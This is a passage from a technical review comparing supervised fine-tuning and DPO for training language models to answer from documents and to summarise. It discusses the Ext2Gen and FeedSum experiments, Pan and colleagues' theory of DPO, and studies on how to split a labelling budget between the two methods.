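Most questions have several acceptable answers. For the harbour bridge, they include "The bridge opened in 1932", "It opened in 1932" and "1932, according to the city archive". SFT on one reference makes one of these the target and gives the model no credit for the others. Song, Yun and colleagues think this is why DPO did better in their study, since pairs can present several good summaries of the same document. Pairs also include mistakes, which are ones that real models make if eight models have answered the question.

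DPO's ideal model scales each answer's starting probability according to its reward, so equally good wordings keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives "The bridge opened in 1932" a probability of 0.2, "It opened in 1932" a probability of 0.1, and various wrong answers the remaining 0.7. If correct answers have a reward of 1, wrong ones have a reward of 0 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor for correct answers is $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. After normalising, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24. The wrong answers have lost most of their probability, but the first correct sentence is still twice as likely as the second. SFT on the first sentence alone reaches its lowest loss when that sentence has a probability of one, which leaves nothing for the second. Real training stops well short of both ideals, and likelihood displacement can pull DPO away from its ideal.

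However, SFT can use more than one reference per question. A developer could train on every good answer in the pool, and SFT would then be missing only the bad answers. Neither experiment included this setup, so the results don't show how much of DPO's advantage came from seeing more good answers and how much came from seeing bad ones.

Song, Yun and colleagues had a language model rate the summaries because human ratings are expensive. They cite an earlier project that spent over $30,000 on detailed human ratings for 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. This cost is a stronger argument for machine feedback than for DPO, because the same ratings can also be used to pick the best summary for SFT.

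### How Ext2Gen trained its models

Song, Choi and Kim assembled about 18,000 training questions from five sources. Two of them, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the search collection MS MARCO, came with their own questions and passages. For the other three, which were news articles, medical papers and government reports, GPT-4o wrote each question and a short answer from a single chunk. The questions asked for facts, instructions, explanations, opinions or yes-or-no answers.

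A language model then compared each answer with the relevant and irrelevant chunks. The researchers dropped the question if the relevant chunk did not support the answer, and removed any irrelevant chunk that did. Removing those chunks separates relevant from irrelevant text more clearly than in ordinary search results, where two or three chunks may each contain the right date.

Ext2Gen is short for "extract-then-generate". The prompt instructs the model to copy out the sentences that help answer the question, then write an answer based on them. For the bridge question, a good output would quote the sentence with the 1932 date, then give that date as the answer. If no sentence helps, the model should return "No Answer".

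Eight models, with 3 to 405 billion parameters, each produced an output for every noisy prompt. For the main SFT model, the reference was the output with the highest average on the four measures (inclusion, the language-model judge, ROUGE-L and BERTScore). For DPO, the researchers formed pairs by two rules. The first used only inclusion and the judge and gave 120,000 pairs, while the second also used ROUGE-L and BERTScore and gave 150,000. That is about seven or eight pairs per question, compared with one reference for SFT.

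Both kinds of training ran for 9,000 steps with 32 examples per step. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training a small set of added parameters. The test had 1,000 new questions, 200 from each source, with up to 25 irrelevant chunks in the prompt as before.

### What DPO added

The DPO rows below are for the second rule, which gave the better average. "Near-ideal outputs" are reference answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote from only the relevant chunks.

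| Model and further training | Inclusion | Judge | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 0.341 | 0.733 | 0.212 | 0.859 | 0.536 |
| SFT on near-ideal outputs | 0.339 | 0.689 | 0.253 | 0.866 | 0.537 |
| SFT on the best output | 0.363 | 0.763 | 0.282 | 0.871 | 0.570 |
| DPO | 0.463 | 0.860 | 0.370 | 0.885 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 0.286 | 0.595 | 0.162 | 0.849 | 0.473 |
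| SFT on near-ideal outputs | 0.266 | 0.591 | 0.226 | 0.861 | 0.486 |
| SFT on the best output | 0.295 | 0.649 | 0.226 | 0.861 | 0.508 |
| DPO | 0.390 | 0.750 | 0.228 | 0.860 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, none | 0.258 | 0.516 | 0.141 | 0.843 | 0.440 |
| SFT on the best output | 0.305 | 0.609 | 0.217 | 0.859 | 0.498 |
| DPO | 0.318 | 0.649 | 0.267 | 0.851 | 0.521 |

The judge's verdicts are the easiest results to interpret. Before any further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama got 918 of every 1,000 questions right when its prompt contained only the relevant chunks, and 733 when noise was added. With the noise still there, DPO raised the score to 860 and SFT raised it to 763. On average across the measures, the DPO model was on a par with the noise-free result, as Song, Choi and Kim say, but its score from the judge was still 58 questions lower. It made up for this on other measures such as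 inclusion, where it scored 0.463, compared with 0.439 for the untrained model with clean prompts.

For the smaller Llama, the average score understates DPO's advantage over SFT. The average was only 0.049 higher with DPO, but the model answered about 100 more questions per 1,000 correctly, as with the larger Llama. ROUGE-L and BERTScore were almost identical for DPO and SFT, so averaging over all four measures roughly halved the apparent difference.

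The advantage was much smaller with Qwen2.5 3B, the only model from another developer, where DPO got 40 more questions right per 1,000 than SFT. If the two scores were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in 16. They aren't quite independent, since both models answered the same questions, so the true chance is probably smaller. SFT alone achieved 70% of DPO's improvement, compared with 24% for the larger Llama.

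Song, Choi and Kim do not explain the difference. The pool of eight models included both of the Llama models they trained but no Qwen model, so only the Llama models trained partly on their own mistakes. That may account for the difference, but it would not explain why the Qwen model also improved more from SFT than either Llama did. A result on one Qwen model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to expect the Llama figures to carry over unchanged to current models.

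### Better extraction, and whether it matters

Song, Choi and Kim could also measure how well the model found its evidence, because its outputs list the sentences it relied on. They matched each extracted sentence to the chunk with the closest wording. Precision is the share of extracted sentences that came from relevant chunks. Recall is the share of relevant chunks from which the model took at least one sentence. If a model copies one sentence from the harbour bridge chunk and one from the railway bridge chunk, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

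| Further training | Precision, 8B | Recall, 8B | Precision, 3B | Recall, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| SFT on the best output | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| DPO, first rule | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| DPO, second rule | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

SFT made both Llama models more selective, but DPO, unlike SFT, helped them find relevant chunks that they had been missing. In the smaller model, SFT and DPO with the second rule had nearly the same precision and differed almost entirely in recall.

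The two DPO models also differed in how much they wrote. The first rule doesn't penalise length, and the larger Llama trained on those pairs extracted 127 words on average and wrote a 59-word answer. With the second rule, it extracted 77 words and wrote 43. The untrained model was in between, with 115 and 46. So DPO taught the model the preferences built into the pairing rule as well as how to find evidence.

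In the Chelmno example, one of the irrelevant chunks gave 450,000 to 500,000 deaths without naming a place. The SFT model copied half a dozen passages, including death tolls for other camps. It then gave two answers, first 450,000 to 500,000 and then 150,000 to 500,000. The DPO model trained with the second rule copied one sentence and gave the correct range of 150,000 to 300,000. Song, Choi and Kim chose this example to illustrate their results, so it shows the kind of error that DPO can prevent but not how often SFT models make it.

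They conclude that robustness to noise depends on balancing precision and recall in extraction. Another of their tests makes this doubtful. When they removed the extraction step from the prompt, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's judge score dropped from 0.733 to 0.602, but the DPO model's dropped from 0.860 to 0.850. If better extraction were the main cause of DPO's gains, removing it should have lowered the DPO model's score more. It seems more likely that training improved how the model uses the chunks in general, and that the extracted sentences reflect this. Without extraction, the DPO model also answered in 1.74 seconds instead of 5.34.

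### Why near-ideal references did not help

The most surprising result came from SFT on near-ideal outputs, which barely changed the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average, from 0.536 to 0.537. After training, the answers were closer in wording to the true ones, and ROUGE-L and BERTScore rose, but fewer answers were correct, with the judge passing 44 fewer per 1,000.

Song, Choi and Kim's explanation is that such references are too ideal for a small model to learn from, and that outputs other models wrote from the same noisy prompt are more realistic targets. They compare training on these outputs to knowledge distillation, in which a small model imitates what larger ones produce for the same input. On this view, a reference written from clean text may lack whatever helps a small model ignore the railway bridge.

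This is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from the effect of selection. The best outputs were chosen from those of eight models, using the same measures that graded the trained models. The near-ideal outputs all came from a single model, with no selection among them. Selection could therefore explain some or all of the difference. A cleaner test would have all eight models write from only the relevant chunks, then pick the best of those outputs by the same measures. Oddly, training on mostly correct answers made a model less accurate, which may point to a problem with the SFT run itself.

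Selecting references by just one measure did not close the gap with DPO either. When Song, Choi and Kim used the output with the best judge verdict as the reference, the 8-billion-parameter model's judge score rose from 0.763 to 0.777, still far below DPO's 0.860, and its ROUGE-L fell from 0.282 to 0.220. Selecting by ROUGE-L or BERTScore raised the target score by only 0.002 and lowered the judge score by 0.015 to 0.019. The researchers call these losses an "alignment tax", meaning that improving a model on one goal makes it worse on others. Selecting by inclusion raised the inclusion score by 0.013 and didn't change the other three.

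### The same comparison on summaries

A summary should rest entirely on the supplied document, so summarisation is also an evidence-grounded task. It is simpler in that there are no irrelevant chunks to ignore. Song, Yun and colleagues took 2,000 documents from each of seven collections, including news, medical papers, government reports, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models summarised all 14,000. Three were older systems such as BART, and the others ranged from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo. After removing failed cases, the researchers had about 125,000 rated summaries, which they named FeedSum.

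Llama 3 70B produced the ratings. It checked each sentence of a summary against the document, and it checked the summary against a list of key facts, which are short statements taken from a human-written summary of the same document. This gives three scores:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are factually correct according to the document.
- Completeness is the share of the key facts that the summary covers.
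- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

A summary could be "chosen" if its three scores averaged at least 80%, and "rejected" if its average was at least 20 points below the chosen one's. In one training pair, GPT-4 Turbo's chosen summary scored 100%, 60% and 100%, averaging 87%. Mistral 7B's rejected summary scored 25%, 60% and 50%, averaging 45%. Both cover the same share of the key facts, so the pair mainly favours accuracy and brevity. The full set had 92,000 pairs, or between six and seven per document.

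The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO, and on single summaries with SFT. They tested the models on 1,400 new documents and added a fourth score, abstractiveness. This is the average share of a summary's single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences that do not occur in the document. The last column leaves this score out.

| Further training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Abstractiveness | Average of four | Average of first three |
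|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| SFT on human summaries | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 | 0.613 | 0.645 |
| SFT on the best summary | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 | 0.651 | 0.672 |
| DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.735 |

DPO scored higher on every measure than SFT on the best summary. The size of SFT's gain depends on whether abstractiveness is counted. SFT on the best summary gained only 0.003 on the average of all four scores. Without abstractiveness, it gained 0.040, nearly 40% of DPO's gain of 0.103. Even SFT on human summaries scored slightly higher than no training when abstractiveness was excluded, although it made the model markedly less faithful.

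### Copying from the document

Every SFT model copied more of its wording from the document than the untrained model did, while the DPO model copied about as much as before. Song, Yun and colleagues argue that a model trained on only one summary of each document falls back on copying sentences, which makes its summaries less coherent.

Imitation could also cause this in a simpler way. SFT trains a model on everything about its reference, including any copied phrases. DPO trains it on the differences between two summaries, so if both contain a similar amount of copying, the training does little to encourage more. This would also favour DPO, but SFT would have the same fault with several references if they all contained copied phrases. If the problem were having only one reference, adding more should help.

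Copying is also sometimes appropriate. When a question has one correct date, repeating the document's words is often the safest option, and the Ext2Gen prompt includes an explicit instruction to copy sentences. The abstractiveness score also measures new wording rather than coherence. The average of the first three scores is therefore probably the better guide for evidence-grounded answers, and it shows a smaller advantage for DPO.

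### Human summaries as references

The human-written references in FeedSum, like the near-ideal outputs in Ext2Gen, should have been excellent but did worse as references than the best output from a pool of models. Using the best model output instead raised the main average by 0.038 in FeedSum and 0.033 in Ext2Gen. Switching from SFT on that output to DPO added another 0.072 and 0.074. In both experiments, the choice of reference mattered about half as much as the choice between SFT and DPO.

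The human summaries may partly explain the FeedSum result. They came with the source collections and had been written for different purposes. Their average length was 7 words for how-to articles, 14 for interviews and 439 for government reports. A 14-word summary of an interview of nearly 1,400 words is closer to a headline. Training on many such examples would encourage short summaries that leave things out, which fits the rise in conciseness and the fall in completeness. The fall in completeness is still striking because the key facts in the test came from human summaries of the same kinds.

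### Training for one quality at a time

Song, Yun and colleagues also trained separate models for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. For each quality, they used the summary that scored highest on it as the SFT reference and formed the DPO pairs by that score alone.

| Target | Change in the target score with SFT | Change in the target score with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | +0.039 | +0.078 |
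| Completeness | +0.014 | +0.057 |
| Conciseness | +0.182 | +0.442 |

DPO moved the target score at least twice as far as SFT each time, but it still had side effects. Training for conciseness lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493 with DPO and to 0.483 with SFT. Training for completeness lowered faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.846 with DPO, whereas SFT raised it slightly, to 0.871. A larger gain on the target score is an advantage only if the target is right, and for a system that answers from documents, more complete answers would not justify less faithful ones.

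### DPO with poor ratings

The quality of the ratings mattered about as much as the training method. Song, Yun and colleagues repeated the DPO run with three cruder kinds of rating, using 92,000 pairs each time. In the simplest, Llama 3 8B gave each summary one overall score from 1 to 5, and in the second, Llama 3 70B did the same. In the third, the 70B model gave separate 1-to-5 scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

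| Ratings used for DPO | Correlation with human ratings | Average of first three scores after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, 8B rater | 0.358 | 0.628 |
| One overall score, 70B rater | 0.470 | 0.662 |
| Three overall scores, 70B rater | 0.589 | 0.662 |
| Sentence and key-fact checks, 70B rater | 0.649 | 0.735 |

With the weakest ratings, DPO did slightly worse than no training (0.632). SFT on the best summary, chosen using the sentence and key-fact checks, scored 0.672, beating all three DPO models trained with cruder ratings. A developer who uses SFT with good ratings may therefore do better than one who uses DPO with crude ratings.

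The researchers attribute the weak results partly to the summaries in the pairs. With three overall scores, 81% of the rejected summaries came from the three older models. Most pairs therefore compared a modern model's summary with an outdated one's, which gives little information about how to improve a summary that is already fairly good. With the detailed checks, the older models' share was 31%, and modern models' summaries were often rejected too.

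Artificial mistakes did not work well either. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on SynFac-Edit, about 5,000 pairs in which language models had altered good clinical summaries to make them worse, and the model's average fell to 0.624. The researchers suggest that the set is too small and too focused on clinical text. Size can't be the whole explanation, because 5,000 pairs from FeedSum raised the average to 0.702.

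### What human raters confirmed

The same Llama 3 70B model rated the training summaries and graded the test summaries, so DPO could have taught the smaller model to score well with that grader in particular. Song, Yun and colleagues report the same overall trends with GPT-4o as the grader. They also paid people to check six models' summaries of 70 documents, with three annotators per task. The annotators checked each sentence for factual errors and each summary for key facts that people had verified.

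Human raters also scored the model higher after DPO. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.774 without further training and 0.879 after DPO with the detailed ratings, almost the same gain as in the automatic grading. Its faithfulness score rose from 0.902 to 0.980. The DPO model also beat Llama 3 70B without further training, which averaged 0.801 and has nearly nine times as many parameters. But the other three models they rated were also trained with DPO, and none of the six was trained with SFT, so the finding that DPO beats SFT on summaries comes only from automatic grading.

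## The case for good reference answers, with comparisons as a later step or none

The case for SFT rests on a reference answer giving the model more information than a rejected one. If the correct year is 1932, a reference answer supplies it, while rejecting 1923 leaves every other year possible. A model learns mainly from the best answers in its training data, so developers should focus on writing or selecting those answers, and treat comparisons as a later refinement or skip them. On this view, DPO did well in Ext2Gen and FeedSum because its pairs contained several good answers to each question, and the rejected answers contributed little.

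In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument about labelling errors. They argued that labelling a poor answer "chosen" does more harm than labelling a good one "rejected". DPO makes the rejected answer less likely, but the model can still produce many other good answers, whereas a poor chosen answer gains probability at the expense of good ones. They therefore dropped any pair whose chosen answer scored lower than a new answer from the model itself, which improved on plain DPO. Their models had only 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The claim that wrongly rejecting a good answer does less harm is also weaker for a question with one correct date, since rejecting "The bridge opened in 1932" leaves few good alternatives.

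### The distribution that DPO converges to

Pan and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen answers to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the same share among rejected answers. If the two answers in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

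where $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The result holds whether or not real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. An answer gains relative to the others if its ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is higher than theirs.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model. Then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ cancel, and the ideal DPO model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly. SFT on the same chosen answers ideally produces the same distribution, so the rejected answers add nothing here. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve, and that it is unreasonable to expect a model much better than those answers.

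However, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and the conclusion does not follow from the formula when $\beta$ is below 1. Suppose the chosen answers to the bridge question are right only 80% of the time, and "anything else" counts as a single answer:

| Answer | Starting model and rejected answers | Chosen answers, and ideal DPO model at $\beta = 1$ | Ideal DPO model at $\beta = 0.5$ |
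|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1923 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal DPO model is right more often than the people who wrote its chosen answers, because DPO extrapolates from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. The ideal SFT model's accuracy stays at 0.80. Since both models are ideal, the formula shows only that comparisons could make a model more accurate than its chosen answers.

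The formula also shows that rejected answers matter little in some cases. If 1923 and 1930 are both rare among the chosen answers, both have low ratios, and it makes little difference how the rejected answers are divided between them. But good answers have to be in the data. Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step does not change an answer's probability if no pair could contain that answer. Their proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. Real models share parameters between answers, so likelihood displacement can raise the probability of answers that no pair contains.

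The independence assumption fits some data better than others. In Ext2Gen, an answer's label depended on the other answer in the pair, so the formula only roughly describes what those models were learning.

### When DPO is nearly SFT

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers, perhaps written by people or a stronger model, stay fixed throughout training. At each step, the model being trained generates a new answer, which counts as rejected without being judged. In this setting, DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers plus a penalty for drift from the starting model.

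The derivation starts from the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. For small margins this weight is close to a straight line:

$$\sigma(-m) \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4}$$

Take the constant $\frac{1}{2}$ first. It gives every pair the same weight, and the downward pushes on the rejected answers then cancel on average, because those answers come from the model's own distribution:

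$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the bridge answer, for example, the model gives the year token 1923 a probability of 0.6. Six samples in ten are therefore 1923, and each lowers that token's score in proportion to 0.4. The other four lower some other token's score, which raises the score of 1923 in proportion to 0.6. Since $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$, these effects cancel on average. Only the upward push on the chosen answers remains, and it equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$.

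The second part of the weight, $-m/4$, depends on how far each answer's log-probability has moved since the start. For the rejected answers, this part averages out to $\frac{\beta^2}{4}$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the drift penalty. For the chosen answers, it slightly changes the weight of the SFT term. If that change is small enough to ignore, the result is

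$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)\Big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the drift penalty has a weight of only 0.05 next to the SFT loss.

The result requires the rejected answers to come from the current model, because answers from other models do not cancel. This excludes Ext2Gen and FeedSum, where other models wrote most of the rejected answers. The margin must also stay small. At a margin of 2, the straight-line approximation gives a weight of zero, while the true weight is 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of only 20 in log-probability produces that margin, which a long answer can reach fairly easily. Pan and colleagues expect the neglected change to increase the weight of the SFT term, but successful DPO training makes margins positive,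 which would reduce it.

The most important assumption for evidence-grounded answers is that the model's own answer always counts as rejected, even if it is correct. A developer who uses a judge would not reject a correct answer of 1932. If the judge skips those samples, the pushes on 1923 no longer cancel but average $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ downwards, so the rejected answers do affect training.

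### Varying the chosen and the rejected answers

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already trained with SFT. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a smaller conversation dataset. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from best to worst. In one series of DPO runs, they always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. In the other, they always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer.

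The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares the tested model's replies to general requests with those of a GPT-4 model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for reply length. The tested model scored 12.7 before DPO.

| Quality of the answer that varied | UltraFeedback, rejected varied | UltraFeedback, chosen varied | Open Assistant 2, rejected varied | Open Assistant 2, chosen varied |
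|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – | 20.9 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Best | – | 36.5 | – | 20.9 |

With UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. The rejected answers covered a slightly wider range of reward scores, so per point of reward, the quality of the chosen answer mattered about five times as much as that of the rejected answer.

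The four other tests cover general knowledge, instruction following, common misconceptions and school maths. On these, the relative importance of chosen and rejected answers depends on the dataset. With Open Assistant 2, improving the chosen answers added 2.4 points on average, while making the rejected answers worse added 0.3. With UltraFeedback, the gains were 2.9 and about 2.2, so the rejected answers mattered nearly as much.

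Changing the chosen or rejected answer also changes the gap in quality between them, which many researchers think DPO needs. Pan and colleagues used further sets of UltraFeedback pairs to separate the effect of this gap from that of the chosen answer's quality. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 and 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

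Another of their results fits the theory less well. Putting on-policy answers into 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weaker. Pan and colleagues take this as further evidence that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. But the gain of almost five points is larger than any effect of rejected-answer quality in the table. Better chosen answers may explain part of it. Pan and colleagues describe the new answers as rejected ones, but their published procedure makes a new answer the chosen one if it outscores the original.

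### Continued SFT against online DPO

Pan and colleagues also compared online DPO with more SFT on the same best answers. The last row of the table is the ordinary DPO run from the previous experiment, which used the worst answers as the rejected ones. All rows use UltraFeedback.

| Further training | AlpacaEval 2 | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFEval) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Maths (GSM8K) |
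|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Continued SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT alone achieved 93% of online DPO's gain. This strongly supports the theorem, although online DPO scored slightly higher on all five tests, and on four of the five with Open Assistant 2.

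Ordinary DPO is harder to reconcile with the pro-SFT position. It used the same chosen answers as SFT and also scored higher on all five tests, by 3 to 5 points on three of them. The theorem does not apply to it because its rejected answers did not come from the current model, and those rejected answers seem to have helped. The SFT learning rate may also have been too low. It was 0.000001, a twentieth of the typical SFT rate for models of this size.

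These tests all cover general chat, knowledge and reasoning, and none supplies documents to answer from. Most chat prompts contain nothing like the misleading 1923 chunk, so these experiments may understate how much a model that works from documents can learn from rejected answers.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) also challenges the equivalence with SFT. It uses almost the same arrangement, with reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones, but describes further SFT on the same reference answers as ineffective and possibly harmful. Both findings could be right, because the self-play model had already gone through SFT on those answers, whereas Pan and colleagues used only prompts that their model had not seen during SFT.

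*SPACE* (2025), which uses a different self-play loss, reports that Mistral-7B improved substantially when the researchers replaced old rejected answers with new ones from the updated model. The reference answers did not change, so the new rejected answers must have contributed. But *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that once the model's own answers match the reference answers, neither has an advantage over the other, and the original self-play loss no longer depends on the model. The reference answers then limit how far the model can improve, much as Pan and colleagues argue.

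### Reference answers first, comparisons second

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested SFT and DPO as alternatives and in sequence. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, write reference answers to the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts for about $40. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They call both "base" models, although both had already gone through SFT.

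For every DPO run, the model produced five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. In the DPO-only run, a separate reward model called ArmoRM picked that pair. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge to compare replies with GPT-4's.

| Further training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
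| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO only, ArmoRM picks | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on reference answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, ArmoRM picks | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| SFT, then DPO, the model picks | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, the model picks using the reference answers | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

SFT beat DPO alone on AlpacaEval for both models. On Arena-Hard, DPO was ahead for Qwen, but the differences for both models were within the margin of error. The results reflect the source of the answers more than the training method, because SFT used answers from DeepSeek-V3 while DPO used the small model's own. When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Llama scored only 28.7 on AlpacaEval after SFT, compared with 49.2 after DPO alone.

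*SeRL* (2025) gives similar evidence from maths. SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's own correct solutions lowered its accuracy on four of five tests, while SFT on solutions from a specialised maths model raised it on all five. So a correct answer is not necessarily a good reference answer, and neither is one from a stronger model, as the near-ideal outputs in Ext2Gen showed.

The ArmoRM results are the clearest evidence for doing SFT first. With the same reward model and procedure, DPO scored 73.9 on AlpacaEval after SFT and 49.2 without it. SFT improves the model's own answers, so the answers chosen for DPO are better too.

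The comparisons still produced large gains after SFT. For Llama, SFT added 28.9 points on AlpacaEval and the final form of DPO added another 19.2. On Arena-Hard, DPO added slightly more than SFT had. These results support using comparisons as a later step rather than leaving them out.

In the last row of the table, the model also uses the reference answers to judge its own answers two at a time. Its prompt includes the reference answer and instructions to check facts against it. This takes ten comparisons per prompt, or 600,000 in all. In separate tests with 11 models as judges, reference answers raised agreement with human verdicts from 73.7% to 79.1%. Judging by word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE) worked much less well and brought Llama to only 56.4 on AlpacaEval.

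This second use suits evidence-grounded answers. A judge that has "The bridge opened in 1932" in its prompt can reject 1923 without working out which chunk describes which bridge. Shi and colleagues found that reference answers helped both models substantially in coding and maths, and less consistently in creative tasks, so they probably also help with questions that have one correct answer.

The effect of a later preference step depends on how the answers in each pair differ. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, mostly within the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback shifted stances by at most 13 points on the three topics they report. The chosen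 and rejected answers usually took similar stances, so the pairs provided little signal for changing the model's stances. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different stances, preference training did change the model's stances. Similarly, pairs that differ mainly in style are unlikely to teach a model to tell the two bridges apart.

### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer who plans to use both methods has to decide how to divide the budget between them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths. They started from base models with up to 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, giving 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% to SFT and the rest to DPO pairs.

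SFT alone was best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, the best results usually came from giving preference data a larger share. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. In maths, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. The patterns were similar with KTO.

Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in maths. The base model often replied with just a number or a phrase, and 10,000 preference pairs did not teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Using under 10% of the budget for SFT first fixed this and improved maths results by 15 to 20%. Instruct models mostly don't have this problem, so developers who start from one may have less need for initial SFT and may see a smaller advantage from SFT with small budgets.

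The exact split may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, the SFT shares that achieved at least 90% of the best score covered between 55 and 75% of the possible range. Shares that met this threshold on a small model also tended to work on a larger one, so a developer can try five splits on the smallest model and use the middle of the acceptable range. In their tests, this came within 5% of the larger model's best score 94.3% of the time.

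However, a 10% tolerance is generous. For the larger Llama in Ext2Gen, any judge score above 0.774 would count as near-optimal, so SFT's 0.763 would only just miss, despite being far below DPO's 0.860. Wang and colleagues also excluded budgets under 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were noisy, so they did not retest SFT's advantage with little data.

Model size may affect the choice too. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that SFT beat DPO by 5.3 points on school maths at 1.5 billion parameters, but that at 7 billion SFT was hardly better than no further training. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.9% accuracy, DPO alone 89.5% and SFT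 followed by DPO 90.1%. Such similar results are unsurprising because, with only two possible answers, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other.

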